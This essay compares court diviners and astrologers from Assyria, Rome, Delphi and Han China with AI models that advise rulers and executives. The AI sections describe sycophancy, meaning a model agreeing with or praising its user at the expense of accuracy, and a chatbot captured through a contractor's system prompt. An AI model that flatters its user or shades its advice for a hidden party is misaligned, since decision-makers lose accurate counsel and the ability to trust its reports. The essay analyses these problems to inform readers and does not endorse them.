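# What the history of court advisers teaches about AI advice to rulers and executives

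## Who advised rulers, and why compare them with AI?

Rulers have taken advice from diviners, astrologers and learned counsellors for at least 4,500 years. Lisa Wilhelmi's *Materiality and Reality of the Communication of Divine Will* (2015) traces the first surviving mention of divination to the 26th century BC, when King Ur-Nanshe of Lagash, in what is now southern Iraq, recorded that he had chosen a priest by oracle. In the 2020s presidents and chief executives began to ask AI models about matters of state and business, and several writers have asked whether the problems of court advice will recur with AI.

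Some of the best records of the older practice are letters that scholars sent in the seventh century BC to the kings of Assyria, an empire centred on northern Iraq. King Esarhaddon, who reigned from 680 to 669 BC, had heard that a raven had dropped something into a building and wanted to know what it meant. The astrologer Balasi sent him a selection of bird omens. By these omens, the raven was a good sign and foretold profits. Karen Radner recounts the exchange in *The Assyrian King and His Scholars* (2009).

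In another letter, Balasi discussed lightning that had ravaged fields at Harihumba. He asked why the king went looking for trouble in a peasant's house, and when he had ever visited Harihumba. In case the king wanted the exact wording, Balasi quoted the omen, which predicted three years of misery for the man concerned, meaning only the man who farmed the field. Eleanor Robson, in *Ancient Knowledge Networks*, reads the quotation as a way to head off the king's worries.

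Balasi had many colleagues. Soon after Esarhaddon conquered Egypt in 671 BC, a scribe in Nineveh, the capital, listed forty-five court scholars: seven astrologers, nine healers who used rituals and incantations, five diviners who read the entrails of sheep, nine physicians, six lamenters who placated angry gods, three men who watched the flight of birds, and six Egyptian experts. Kings asked them whether to attack a city, when to travel, and what to do for a sick prince. In 667 BC one astrologer advised Ashurbanipal, Esarhaddon's son and successor, to appear in public only rarely until Mars had settled.

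The king was the scholars' main patron, and a place near him paid well but was insecure. Wilhelmi cites one scholar who fell from favour and another who complained that he was making bricks instead of practising his profession. All the scholars swore an oath to the king, and some who worked far from court seem to have had sons living at the palace, in effect as hostages. Palace clerks of the previous century included scholars in their lists of bread and wine. Historians still dispute whether the lists record regular rations or extras for special occasions, according to *Assyrian scholarly professions*, Robson's page on Oracc, an online library of cuneiform texts. The chief healer Adad-shumu-usur also treated private clients and probably drew an income from a temple, and Robson senses some autonomy in his letters.

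### How the techniques worked

Astrologers at the Assyrian court used a reference series of about seventy clay tablets called *Enuma Anu Ellil*. Each entry paired an observation with a prediction. For example, if Venus stood behind the Moon, the king would have no rival, and if Venus entered the Moon, his son would seize the throne. According to Oracc's *Technical terms*, almost all the predictions concerned public matters: the king and his army, the country's enemies, floods, harvests and disease.

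The scholar had to use judgement, even though in principle the system left no room for it. He first had to decide which features of the sky mattered, and then find the right entry in a work too long to memorise. He could also draw on oral tradition and on omens from outside the series, and use learned commentaries to treat one phenomenon as the equivalent of another. He even had to interpret the place names. According to the series, a new moon on the thirtieth day of the first month meant that "Subartu" would devour the "Ahlamu". The astrologer Nabu-ahhe-eriba added a short gloss for the king, "We are Subartu", which turned the archaic prediction into good news for Assyria.

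Omens were read as warnings of harm that the right ritual could avert. This made forecasts very hard to test. If the king stayed well after a bad omen and a ritual, he could not tell whether the omen had been false or the ritual had worked.

In liver reading, or extispicy, diviners put the king's yes-or-no question to the sun god Shamash during the sacrifice of a sheep. Things That Talk, a website about historical objects, quotes Esarhaddon's plea: "give me a firm positive answer". The diviners then inspected the liver, lungs, breastbone, heart, colon and vertebrae, in that order, and counted the favourable and unfavourable marks. In one report that Wilhelmi describes, they found five unfavourable marks and no favourable ones, so the answer was no. They could also repeat the procedure. One record in Ivan Starr's edition of the queries, *Queries to the Sungod* (1990), includes findings from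 two animals, the first with sixteen coils in its colon and the second with fourteen.

Diviners counted marks to reach a result, but they could use their own judgment at several points. A diviner decided whether a groove or a twist of flesh counted as a mark. Certain "joker" signs could reverse the result or void the question. The commentaries often offered six or seven equivalent omens for one phenomenon, and he needed only one. Robson notes that the surviving reports draw on sixty-four different omens out of many thousands. Somebody also had to frame the question. If the question was whether to send a particular officer against a city, the king could not learn from a yes whether a better officer was available. Diviners could also combine techniques. A conclusion from the stars "could be refined through extispicy", according to *Divination culture and the handling of the future*, so a scholar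 who disliked one result had a respectable reason to seek another.

Esarhaddon's astrologers could not cast horoscopes because nobody had yet invented the zodiac. In the late fifth century BC, some Babylonian scholars began to forecast a person's life from the date of birth, and Greek and Roman astrologers developed this into the elaborate system that later courts used. The astrologer works out where the Sun, Moon and planets stood in the twelve signs at the moment of birth and which sign was rising on the horizon, then interprets each position and the angles between them. The rising point moves by about 15 degrees an hour, half a sign on average, so a vague birth time allows more than one chart. A single chart contains dozens of indications, many of them contradictory, and the astrologer decides which to give the most weight.

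### How a language model becomes an adviser

A large language model is first trained to predict text. The provider, the company that trains the model and sets its default behaviour, runs it through an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but this stage alone does not make it answer questions reliably.

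Training on human ratings supplies that. In the classic version, people see two answers to the same question, A and B, and pick the better one. From many such choices the provider fits a second model that gives every answer a score *r*, such that

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The provider then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. An answer's truth affects its score only as far as raters recognise and reward it, and raters who enjoy hearing their own opinions will push the model towards agreement. Providers now also use ratings from other AI models. They add automatic checks for tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but the questions a head of government asks rarely have such answers.

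Three more things shape what the user reads. Providers write rules for their models, such as what to refuse and how to handle contested political subjects, and train the models to follow them. Whoever builds a particular service, perhaps a contractor for a ministry, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and the user usually doesn't see. The software may also fetch documents from the web or an organisation's own files while the model is answering, and the answer then relies on those documents.

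The room for interpretation is therefore at least as wide as it was for a diviner with seven equivalent omens. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area. The summary leaves some things out, and the official sees only the result. Footnotes help less than they seem to. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson points out that when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe its answer came from there. She adds that a reader can still check whether the source supports the claim, but this takes time. The Assyrian king had the advantage of keeping the tablets in his palace.

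### Flattery, shading, capture and sycophancy

Four words need fixed meanings, and all of them refer to a principal, the person who receives advice and decides.

Shading is any change to a forecast or report away from what the adviser believes, whatever the motive. For example, Wilhelmi cites an Assyrian scholar who admitted that he had falsified a liver reading because he feared the people threatening him.

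Flattery is shading meant to please the principal. Balasi's soothing letter about the lightning at Harihumba would be flattery if he privately thought the lightning threatened the king, but wrote otherwise because the king was in no mood for bad news. If he believed what he wrote, it was honest advice. We cannot tell which it was from the letter alone, and the same difficulty affects most historical accusations of flattery.

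Capture occurs when someone controls the advice and has interests that differ from the principal's or the public's. If a defence contractor supplies a ministry's chatbot and writes a system prompt that favours its own equipment, the contractor has captured the adviser. Capture does not require flattery, because the minister may find the answers unwelcome.

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with its user, or praise the user, at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model might praise a takeover plan when a chief executive presents it as her own, but list its flaws when she presents it as a rival's. Sycophancy resembles flattery in its effect, but the term describes only a pattern in the answers, whatever the model believes or intends. This makes it easier to measure in a model than flattery is in a courtier.

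### Who has made the comparison

Comparisons between diviners and modern advisers are older than chatbots. *Before Tea Leaves*, a book review by William Hallo (2005), opens by describing Nineveh under Ashurbanipal in 652–648 BC in terms meant to make readers think of Washington in 2003: an administration bent on war, short of public support and supplied with timely intelligence that victory was assured.

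In *Steering Clear of Sycophants* (Genealogies of Modernity), the historian Elizabeth Stice applies to chatbots the advice of two Renaissance manuals for princes, Machiavelli's *The Prince* (1513) and Erasmus's *The Education of a Christian Prince* (1516). Machiavelli and Erasmus disagreed about most things, but both warned against flatterers. Erasmus held that a prince who listens to flatterers ends up under their control. Machiavelli thought that a prince who guards against flattery by letting everyone tell him the truth loses their respect. Stice argues that flatterers used to gather around the powerful, whereas now anyone with a chatbot has a tireless one, and she calls AI "often an exact parallel" to the people who would serve a prince at court. That claim is too strong, because she writes as though AI *intends* to flatter and relies on general observations about chatbots when she would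 need to test their answers. Her use of Machiavelli is more valuable, because the problem he describes concerns the prince's position and would exist with any sort of adviser.

By late 2026 commentators were asking the question about heads of state. Bryson's remarks come from an October interview with a South Korean journalist about presidents and AI "oracles". *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), which the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo published in *Time* on 8 November, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Her warning is more about sycophancy than capture. She adds that sycophancy is worse in a machine because a president who discounts praise from an ambitious aide may not discount it from software that appears to have no ambitions.

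The comparison between Assyrian scholars and AI models is about incentives. The scholars depended on the king's favour, and he could not master their learning well enough to check it all himself. An AI model's answers come out of training that rewarded approval, the provider earns money when users come back, and the ruler or executive again has trouble checking the work. The comparison holds even though the advice has different sources. A model has been trained on a great deal of text about sieges, budgets and treaties, and its answer may be excellent, whereas the sheep's livers that the scholars read for omens held no information about a siege.

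Court advisers and AI models can be compared if some process leads both to favour pleasing answers over accurate ones. Training on ratings can be such a process, even if no one intends it, so the comparison can work even though a model draws no salary and fears no punishment. Experiments, rather than history, are needed to find out whether such training has in fact produced flattering models. Historical records can still show how advice went wrong under similar pressures and what rulers tried in response, though they vary greatly in quality.

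### Three grades of historical evidence

The best grade of evidence, *archive*, covers letters, reports and accounts that people wrote in the course of their work and that survive in the original or a reliable copy. It includes the Assyrian correspondence, in which Radner counts some 1,300 letters and reports to Esarhaddon and Ashurbanipal. Even this grade has large gaps. *Official Epistolography* puts the state letters from Nineveh at about 2,800, and calculates that all the surviving Assyrian royal correspondence of the period covers no more than thirty years. Almost all the scholars' correspondence found at Nineveh was sent by them to the palace. Archaeologists have found no large private archives of the scholars and almost none of the wooden writing boards, and what people said aloud is lost. An archive can establish what an adviser told the king, but seldom what he believed.

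The middle grade, *chronicle*, covers annals, court histories and memoirs whose authors wanted someone to look good or bad. Assyrian kings commissioned yearly accounts of their own reigns, and editors reshaped them. King Sin-sharru-ishkun, who ruled in the empire's last years, claimed in some inscriptions that he had rebuilt an ancient temple at Assur. Robson finds no independent evidence of the earlier temple, and in another inscription the king claimed to have built the new one on waste land where none had stood. Chronicles are often right about public events, such as wars and executions. They are least reliable about private conversations and motives, which are the subject of most stories about flatterers.

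The lowest grade is *legend*. Assyrian scholars traced their learning to seven fish-men whom the god of wisdom sent up from the waters beneath the earth to teach people the sciences and crafts. Berossus, a Babylonian who wrote in Greek around 300 BC, retold the story centuries after the Assyrian empire fell. Such legends are good evidence of how a society thought about advisers, but not of whether a particular king received or ignored a piece of advice. Grades apply to episodes rather than whole books, because an ancient historian may copy a genuine letter on one page and repeat a folk tale on the next.

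## Did advisers tell rulers what they wanted to hear?

Some advisers did. Soon after Esarhaddon became king of Assyria, a Babylonian scholar named Bel-ushezib wrote to him that the court's scholars had agreed to hide bad omens from the previous king. This is the most detailed accusation in the surviving Assyrian letters that scholars distorted their forecasts. It is much harder to prove that scholars who merely wrote comforting letters were telling the king what he wanted to hear, and some scholars sent him unwelcome news.

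An adviser can make a forecast more pleasing by choosing the favorable reading of an ambiguous sign, hiding a bad sign, or inventing a good one. Assyrian scholars chose between readings all the time, but there is seldom proof that they did so to flatter. The evidence that they hid bad signs comes mainly from Bel-ushezib's letter, and the evidence that they invented good ones is circumstantial.

### What the scholars could lose

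The scholars had no formal right to their posts. In a chapter of *Official Epistolography and the Language(s) of Power* (2015), Karen Radner describes their tie to the king as patronage, a personal exchange of services for favours that the king could end at any moment. Esarhaddon apparently saw it the same way. One scholar's son quoted him as saying that a servant had looked after him and so deserved a favour, which was to lead the scholars and have a place near the king for as long as he was in Assyria. The son was writing to the crown prince, Ashurbanipal, who had neglected him, and he evidently hoped that the prince would follow Esarhaddon's example.

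Another of Ashurbanipal's scholars was more direct. The prince had twice told him to leave for the city of Assur, although no sacrifice or ritual required him there. The scholar complained that the prince should have come out to see him. He begged the prince either to wipe away his tears or to tell him "Go and die!", and said he would obey.

Even the best-connected scholars could be dismissed. Urad-Gula, a healer, lost his place although his father, Adad-shumu-usur, was the king's chief healer and their family dominated the court's scholars. His father had to ask for his return without losing favour himself. In that petition he called on six gods to bless the king, whereas he had called on only two in a routine letter about a royal baby. Urad-Gula also pleaded his own case at great length, according to History Today's *The Stylus is Mightier than the Sword*. Other outcasts, called "dead dogs"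 in the letters, begged to come back, while scholars with secure positions threatened to have their rivals banished. Of the forty-five men on the Nineveh list of court scholars, at most sixteen appear elsewhere in the royal letters. In *Ancient Knowledge Networks*, Robson takes this as one sign that membership of the king's circle kept changing.

Provincial governors were in a more secure position. Sargon II, Esarhaddon's grandfather, accused the governor of his new capital of lying about some unbuilt houses. This amounted to a charge of embezzlement, for which the man could have been executed. The governor told him to send someone to look at the houses. Another governor criticized Sargon's plan for settling Arab herders and proposed a different one. Radner contrasts a typical governor's "Whatever the king, my lord, commands" with a scholar's "You are able, wise and circumspect". She attributes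 the difference partly to the governors' formal appointments and partly to their use of secretaries, since scholars wrote their own letters. The comparison is a little uneven, because her governors served Sargon and her scholars served his grandson and great-grandson, but it suggests that a man with rules to protect him could be blunter.

An adviser could sound anxious and soften his wording but still report accurately. In 670 BC Esarhaddon repeatedly asked the astrologer Balasi about a solar eclipse, which he feared had already taken place. Assyrians considered such eclipses especially dangerous to the king. Balasi could predict when one was possible, so he knew the fear was unfounded. He replied that the eclipse had not occurred and gave the dates on which he would keep watch, without telling the king he was wrong. He also worried that the king must have given up on him. Radner suspects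 this worry was partly for show, because Balasi was already the crown prince's tutor and felt sure of the king's respect.

Adad-shumu-usur did something similar when a string of healing stones that Esarhaddon had acquired on campaign did not work. The healer agreed that what the king said was "quite correct". He then reminded the king that he had warned him in enemy country that such stones did not suit Assyria, politely implying that Esarhaddon should have listened.

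### Choosing the pleasant reading

When an eclipse occurred while the sky over the king's city was obscured, one astrologer presented this as good news. He wrote that the great gods had hidden the eclipse there, so "this eclipse is not directed against the king, my lord, or his country", and that the king should rejoice. The Ancient History Sourcebook includes the report in an old translation by R. Campbell Thompson.

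The astrologer might have gained from relieving the king, and a less friendly interpreter could have argued that the gods were denying the king a warning. But the astrologer also told the king to have a protective ritual performed and to ask for observations from Assur, Babylon, Nippur, Uruk and Borsippa. If he had only wanted to please, he would have had little reason to call for more reports that might spoil the good news. The letter is archive-grade evidence, but it does not record how the king responded.

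In another report, which appears in Fordham University's *Babylonian Astrology*, the chief scribe Ishtar-shum-eresh told the king that he and his colleagues had looked for Mars two or three times and could not see it. He guessed that the king would ask whether the planet's absence was an omen, and answered that it was not. The answer was reassuring, but Ishtar-shum-eresh had also declined to invent an omen. A scholar looking for work could have declared the missing planet a threat and recommended a ritual.

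Diviners had long given this kind of qualified comfort. In the eighteenth century BC Ashqudum, a diviner who had married into the royal family of Mari on the Euphrates, told King Zimri-Lim that a recent lunar eclipse did not threaten him. He had checked by reading the entrails of sheep, but said further readings were needed to confirm the answer. His marriage gave him good reason to keep the king alive as well as happy.

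These cases differ from Nabu-ahhe-eriba's gloss "We are Subartu" only in how much room they left for doubt. Historians cannot show in any of them that the scholar believed the unfavorable reading but sent the favorable one.

### Reassurance in good faith

The scholars' behaviour after bad omens is better evidence of their sincerity than their wording. When an eclipse threatened the king, the court could place a substitute on the throne and later kill him, so that the evil fell on him instead of the king. In an eighth-century version of the ritual, the substitute first toured the cities of Assyria with a retinue for at least ten days. Adad-shumu-usur travelled to Babylonia to oversee one such ritual. On another occasion, the healer Marduk-shakin-shumi performed twenty-one prayers and incantations on a river bank against the evil of an eclipse, and the lamenter Urad-Ea performed another set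 on the palace roof that evening.

People rarely go to such lengths over a danger they think is imaginary. When a healer then told the king he was safe, the healer was reporting that the treatment was complete. He was wrong about how eclipses work, but he was not deceiving anyone. Most of the comfort in the letters was honest in the same way, since the scholars' job was to deal with threats as well as to announce them.

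The scholars did report bad omens to the king. Radner cites a report about a falcon that caught its prey and lost it to another falcon. The scholars told the king that this was a bad omen and that it foretold a death. They could have left it out if they had only wanted to please him.

Bad omens called for rituals, which gave work to healers and lamenters, so these advisers did not always have a professional interest in calming the king. An alarming forecast could also be a way to steer him.

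### Suppressing a bad sign

Bel-ushezib's accusation concerned the reign of Esarhaddon's father, Sennacherib, who ruled from 704 BC until his murder in 681. According to Bel-ushezib, Kalbu, who held the court's most prestigious title, master-scholar, made a pact with the scribes and diviners behind the king's back. If an unfavourable sign appeared, they would tell Sennacherib that it was "obscure".

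The lie was cautious because a false promise of safety would have exposed the scholars if disaster followed, while reporting an obscure sign committed them to no prediction. Robson thinks that Kalbu feared angering the king, so the pact protected the scholars. But by the logic of Assyrian divination it did the king serious harm, because he could not order a ritual against a warning he had never received.

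The pact held until a demon came, which Robson thinks was perhaps an epidemic. Sennacherib then threatened to punish the scholars if they ever again failed to report a sign unfavourable to him, but the tablet is broken where he named the penalty. Although Sennacherib had just been murdered, Bel-ushezib wrote that the scholars reported every portent from then on and that the king "did stay alive and exercise the kingship".

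Nobody knows what happened to Kalbu. Robson is sure that Sennacherib replaced him and thinks the king may have executed him. Later scribes listed three master-scholars for Sennacherib, when most Assyrian kings had one. This fits a dismissal but does not prove one, because the third man may have served in Babylon while Kalbu was in Nineveh.

Bel-ushezib's letter is strong evidence of what he told Esarhaddon. His story about Kalbu is less reliable, more like a chronicle, because he was describing a previous reign and wanted something. In the same letter he claimed to have foretold from the stars that Esarhaddon would be king, and he urged him to reject scholars who reported only the most favourable omens. A king who took this advice would need frank scholars, and Bel-ushezib was presenting himself as one.

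No doctored report survives from Kalbu's time. Robson suggests that Sennacherib may have ordered the dishonest reports destroyed. Radner notes in her chapter for Procházka and colleagues that no letters in Assyrian are known from Sennacherib's reign at all, which suggests a simpler explanation. Honest reports from those years are missing too, so the lack of doctored ones is not evidence for or against the pact.

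Still, the story is plausible. The scholars had the motive, the king could not watch the whole sky, and only a small group had to keep quiet. Fear could corrupt a report, as it did when a scholar falsified the liver reading he later admitted to, though the threat to him did not come from the king.

### Inventing a good sign

Historians can sometimes detect a forged text. The Cruciform Monument bears a supposed royal edict of the twenty-third century BC, granting rights and income to a temple at Sippar in Babylonia. Its language and historical details show that someone composed it several centuries later, presumably to support the temple's claims. Scribes went on copying it until at least the sixth century BC. The forgers wanted income and were not trying to please a king, but their work shows that educated men in the region would fabricate an ancient authority when they needed one. Historians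 cannot check a diviner's report of a mark on a sheep's liver in the same way, because only the report survives.

Good omens announced after the event deserve particular suspicion. In an inscription from 679 BC, Esarhaddon declared that dreams and oracles had promised him a secure throne and a long reign. He also described favourable movements of the Sun, the Moon, Venus and Mars before he became king. The inscription was written to glorify him, after he had taken the throne. Bel-ushezib's claim to have predicted his rise has the same weakness, because Esarhaddon was already king when Bel-ushezib made it in this letter. Both men may have picked real observations out of a much larger number, or someone may have made the signs up. Esarhaddon reigned for about eleven years.

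Ashurbanipal's scholars had a subtler way to produce good omens, which was to add new ones to the omen literature. Some existing entries connected a sign with something that had happened to a particular king. After Ashurbanipal recaptured Babylon from his rebellious brother in 648 BC, scholars added entries about him, his brother and his enemies from Elam, in what is now south-western Iran. One diviner also asked the king whether to include some new lung and liver omens in the standard handbook. Robson knows of only one or perhaps two tablets with such omens, so the plan probably did not get far. But if the king helped to decide what counted as a good sign, his diviners could later please him while following the rules exactly.

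### The flattery that nobody recorded

Nobody has a reason to investigate flattery that does no harm. We know about Kalbu's pact because an epidemic broke out and Bel-ushezib, a scholar with an interest in the matter, wrote about the pact. Without the epidemic, Sennacherib might never have asked about the missing omens, and Bel-ushezib would have had a weaker story to tell.

Ashurbanipal credited his victory over Elam partly to favourable signs, dreams, oracles and messages from ecstatic prophets, and recorded them with pride. Some of those messages may have come from people who were telling him what he hoped to hear. Nobody had cause to ask because he won, but the same messages could have become a famous example of flattery if he had lost.

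The surviving cases probably make flattery look rarer than it was, and more often disastrous. Accusations can also make it look more common than it was, because scholars competed for the same positions and gained when a rival fell. We therefore can't tell how common flattery was from one detailed accusation in so large an archive. The archive also lacks face-to-face conversations, where flattery is easiest, because scholars at court generally wrote to the king when they could not see him.

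## How were forecasts used to steer a ruler?

A forecast can move a ruler to act, so anyone who wanted a particular decision from him had a reason to control the forecast. Some advisers did this for their own ends. In other cases a faction bribed or frightened the adviser, or an official who controlled the ruler's visitors or schedule decided which advice reached him and when. All of these are forms of capture. Kalbu and his colleagues at Nineveh seem to have hidden omens mainly to stay out of trouble, whereas people who captured a forecast wanted to influence the ruler's decision.

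### Advisers who steered

Johannes Kepler, the astronomer who worked out that planets move in ellipses, served the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II in Prague as Imperial Mathematician. Greenbaum, in the *Introduction* to a collection of Kepler's astrological writings, notes that the post included astrological services. Kepler did not practice astrology only for money. Some 900 to 1,000 of his charts survive, many of them for relatives and friends.

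Horoscopes were already part of the dispute over Rudolf's succession before Kepler took the post. By 1600 the emperor was still unmarried, and people were pressing him to name a successor. Meskens's *Astrology and the Archduke* (2021) published two letters by Tycho Brahe, Kepler's predecessor, on the horoscope of one obvious candidate, Rudolf's brother Albert.

By early 1611 another brother, Matthias, had taken Hungary from Rudolf and was about to take Bohemia. In February Rudolf's kinsman Leopold, a bishop, marched a private army into Prague to help the emperor. Leopold's mercenaries came expecting to loot Protestant gold, according to The Analog Antiquarian's *The Harmony of the World* (2026), and the city's Lutherans turned on Rudolf. That spring Kepler wrote to an official about Rudolf and astrology. Culture and Cosmos' *Kepler's Astrology* includes the letter in English.

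When Emperor Rudolf's opponents asked Kepler what the stars foretold, he told them that the emperor would live long and that trouble was coming for Matthias. He put little weight on these indications himself, and chose them because they would make the opponents less confident. He did not want Rudolf to hear the same forecast, because the emperor was credulous and might become hopeful at the wrong moment and neglect the settlement that friendly princes could still arrange for him. Kepler warned that a clever astrologer could do a monarch great harm, and he wanted astrology kept from the emperor and out of his counsellors' minds, including the part that he himself believed in.

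Rudolf died in January 1612, about nine months later, and Matthias succeeded him as emperor.

Kepler had slanted his answer to Rudolf's opponents in the emperor's favour. He also steered Rudolf by staying silent, because an emperor with no good news from the stars was more likely to negotiate. Kepler's letter is archival evidence, but he was writing to an official on the emperor's side and had good reason to make his answers sound loyal. He did at least tell the official what he was doing, so someone else could have objected.

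Ten years earlier, Kepler had been more hopeful about astrology in government. Campion (2020), in *Johannes' Kepler's Political Cosmology, Psychological Astrology and the Archaeology of Knowledge*, describes how he looked for planetary positions that had coincided with violence and warned governments when they were due again. Mars and Saturn had stood together during the St Bartholomew's Day massacre in Paris in 1572, and would do so again in September 1602. Kepler advised the authorities to hold no meetings that August and September, or to break them up, or, better still, to quickly remove whatever was making people angry.

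A minister could judge much of that advice without believing in astrology, because he could find out whether people had a grievance. But in 1611 the questions were how long Rudolf would live and which brother faced trouble, and nobody could check the answers in time to use them.

The Roman emperor Tiberius, who ruled from AD 14 to 37, received a similar forecast from his astrologer Thrasyllus. In the last year of Tiberius's reign, Macro, the commander of the imperial guard, invented complaints against a nobleman named Domitius and many others, and backed them with testimony taken under torture. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 58.27), Thrasyllus then falsely told Tiberius that he would live another ten years, reasoning that an emperor who thought he had plenty of time would not hurry to execute anyone.

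Tiberius put the matter off and showed no anger when the senate postponed sentencing because the defendants had contradicted the tortured witnesses. One woman wounded herself and died in prison, and the elderly senator Lucius Arruntius killed himself because he did not want to live under the next emperor. The others survived. The senate had already condemned some of them, but the law required ten days between sentence and execution, and Tiberius died before the ten days were up.

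The forecast may have harmed the emperor. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 58.28* that Tiberius, who was seventy-seven and had been ill for some time, trusted it so much that he neither consulted his physicians nor changed his way of life. In Dio's account, his heir Gaius, better known as Caligula, finally smothered him, so going without a doctor did not by itself kill him.

The story is at best as reliable as a chronicle. Dio wrote more than a century and a half after the events, and an earlier Roman biographer reports the deception only as something some people said. Dio also had no obvious way to know that Thrasyllus was lying. He notes that Thrasyllus predicted his own death to the hour, implying that the astrologer could have done the same for Tiberius. For anyone who doubts astrology, an honest mistake is just as likely. The defendants might have survived anyway, because the testimony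 was contradictory and the emperor was visibly dying.

If Dio is right, Thrasyllus lied to save innocent people. The lie still counts as capture under the definition used here, because Thrasyllus wanted the accused to live, Tiberius wanted to be free to kill them, and the astrologer took part of that decision away from him without his knowledge. Capture concerns who controls the advice, and a person can have a good reason to take control of it, even though the word suggests wrongdoing. Thrasyllus's lie would then be a justified capture that benefited the public but harmed a sick man who believed him.

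There is also a practical reason not to excuse well-meant deception. Macro and Thrasyllus both gave Tiberius false information about the same defendants, Macro to destroy them and Thrasyllus to save them. Tiberius detected neither lie. A rule that let well-meaning advisers deceive him would have depended on each adviser's opinion of his own motives, and Macro would no doubt have said his were good.

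### Factions that steered

A faction without its own adviser could bribe someone else's. The Greek historian Herodotus, writing in the later fifth century BC, describes two such cases at Delphi, where a priestess called the Pythia spoke for the god Apollo.

The Alcmaeonids, an exiled Athenian family, wanted to drive the tyrant Hippias out of Athens but were not strong enough. They had contracted to rebuild the temple at Delphi, and gave it a marble front that the contract did not require. In book 5 of the *Histories*, Herodotus reports an Athenian story that they also bribed the Pythia, the oracle's priestess, to tell every Spartan who came to her, on private or public business, that Sparta must free Athens. The Spartans heard this so often that they sent an army, although Hippias's family were their friends. The army lost, but a second expedition under King Cleomenes forced Hippias out in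 510 BC.

Every answer the Spartans received came from one source, which the Alcmaeonids had paid. Spartans who visited at different times with different questions all brought home the same instruction, and this repetition probably made the fraud more convincing because it looked like confirmation.

About twenty years later Cleomenes arranged a fraud of his own. Sparta had two kings, and he wanted to depose the other one, Demaratus. There was an old rumour that Demaratus was not the son of the previous king, Ariston. When the Spartans disagreed about it, they referred the question to Delphi, as Cleomenes had intended. According to book 6 of the *Histories*, he had already won over Cobon, an influential man at Delphi, who persuaded the priestess Perialla to answer that Ariston was not the father. Demaratus lost his throne. When the affair later came out, Cobon went into exile and Perialla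 lost her office.

The second story is more credible because Herodotus names the people involved and describes their punishments. He attributes the first to the Athenians, but the Spartans also had a motive to believe it, since they came to regret expelling their friends and a bribed oracle was a convenient excuse. Both stories are only as reliable as a chronicle, and Herodotus collected them decades after the events.

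An oracle could also influence the people around a ruler. In 671 BC, on his way to conquer Egypt, Esarhaddon of Assyria received an encouraging oracle near the city of Harran. Soon afterwards a slave woman in the same area began to prophesy that the god Nusku had given the kingship to a man named Sasi and would destroy the family of Sennacherib, Esarhaddon's father. We know this from the letters of Nabu-rehtu-ushur, who reported the prophecy to Esarhaddon, accused Sasi and others of conspiracy and urged the king to save his own life. A Babylonian chronicle records that the king put many of his high officials to death in 670 BC.

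Such a prophecy was useful to plotters because it let an official join them and still think of himself as obeying the gods. The letters are strong evidence that the accusation was made, but they come from the accuser and do not establish whether anyone prompted the woman to prophesy. She may have believed every word, and Sasi's supporters may simply have made use of her.

Kudurru, a Babylonian scholar, told King Esarhaddon that officials had made him ask the gods whether the chief eunuch would become king. He gave a favourable answer but confessed that he had falsified the liver reading out of fear. Historians often connect this episode with the conspiracy of 670 BC. His confession doesn't prove that he falsified the reading, because he had good reason to call his answer fraudulent once the king might hear of it.

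The king learned of such things partly because he had made it a crime not to report them. In *Creating an Empire of Informers*, Tushingham (2024) describes the covenant of 672 BC, in which Esarhaddon obliged subjects across the empire to watch one another for disloyalty to him and his heir. They swore to report suspicious activity and, in certain cases, to act against dissidents themselves. This gave the king many more sources, but it also let informers steer him, because a false accusation could destroy a rival. Tushingham treats the *Story of Ahiqar*, an ancient tale about a wrongful accusation, as a literary response to the covenant.

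In 7 BC an astrological report helped to destroy a Chinese chancellor. Chinese astrologers associated the Heart, three stars in Scorpius, with the emperor and his sons, and believed the ruler might die if Mars lingered there. When Emperor Cheng of the Han dynasty received a report that Mars was doing so, Ben Li, an official skilled in astrology, said that a great minister should bear the misfortune instead. The emperor sent his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, an edict blaming him for the troubles of the realm, and Zhai killed himself the same day. The emperor kept the reason secret, gave Zhai a magnificent funeral, and died within weeks.

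In 1991 the historian Huang Yi-long published calculations of where Mars had really stood each time Chinese historians reported it lingering in the Heart. Of the 23 reports, 17 were false, including the one that preceded Zhai's death. Mars did linger in the Heart nearly forty times from the Han period onwards, but the Chinese historians left out most of those occasions.

A false record does not always mean that somebody deceived a ruler. A copyist could have mistaken a date, or a historian who knew that an emperor had died could have added a suitable omen afterwards. Only a report made at the time could have steered anyone. The evidence for such a report is stronger in Zhai's case than in most because the official Han history, finished about a century later, describes people acting on the omen. It does not name a forger. Zhai's rivals stood to gain from his fall, but so did Emperor Cheng,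 who feared for his life and wanted someone else to die in his place. He may have been deceived by the false report or glad to have it.

Some historians think that Han officials widely used omens to criticise emperors. Educated people of the time believed that Heaven sent disasters and strange sights to warn a ruler who governed badly, so an official could criticise the emperor indirectly by reporting an earthquake. Hans Bielenstein, in *An Interpretation of the Portents in the Ts'ien-Han-shu* (1950), compared the number of omens in the official history across reigns and concluded that officials reported more of them when they disapproved of the government. Wolfram Eberhard, in *The Political Function of Astronomy and Astronomers in Han China* (1957), also treated the reports largely as political instruments.

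The counts are hard to interpret. Floods and earthquakes do not occur at a steady rate, and a run of real disasters could have both filled the records and made a government unpopular. The compilers also knew how each reign had ended and could choose omens to fit. Solar eclipses provide a better test, because astronomers can calculate how many were visible and compare that number with the reports. Even then, an official who left out one eclipse and reported the next may have been making a political point, or clouds may have hidden the first. An official who used a real eclipse to say what he honestly thought of the emperor's policy was giving frank advice, but inventing the eclipse made it shading.

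### Control of access and timing

The Assyrian ritual of the substitute king shows how much an adviser could influence a ruler's movements without changing a forecast. For up to a hundred days, the substitute sat on the throne while the real king kept out of sight, and his scholars addressed him in their letters as "the farmer". King Esarhaddon continued to receive reports and give orders during the ritual, so he still governed. But his scholars advised him when to withdraw and when he could safely return, based on eclipses that he could not predict himself.

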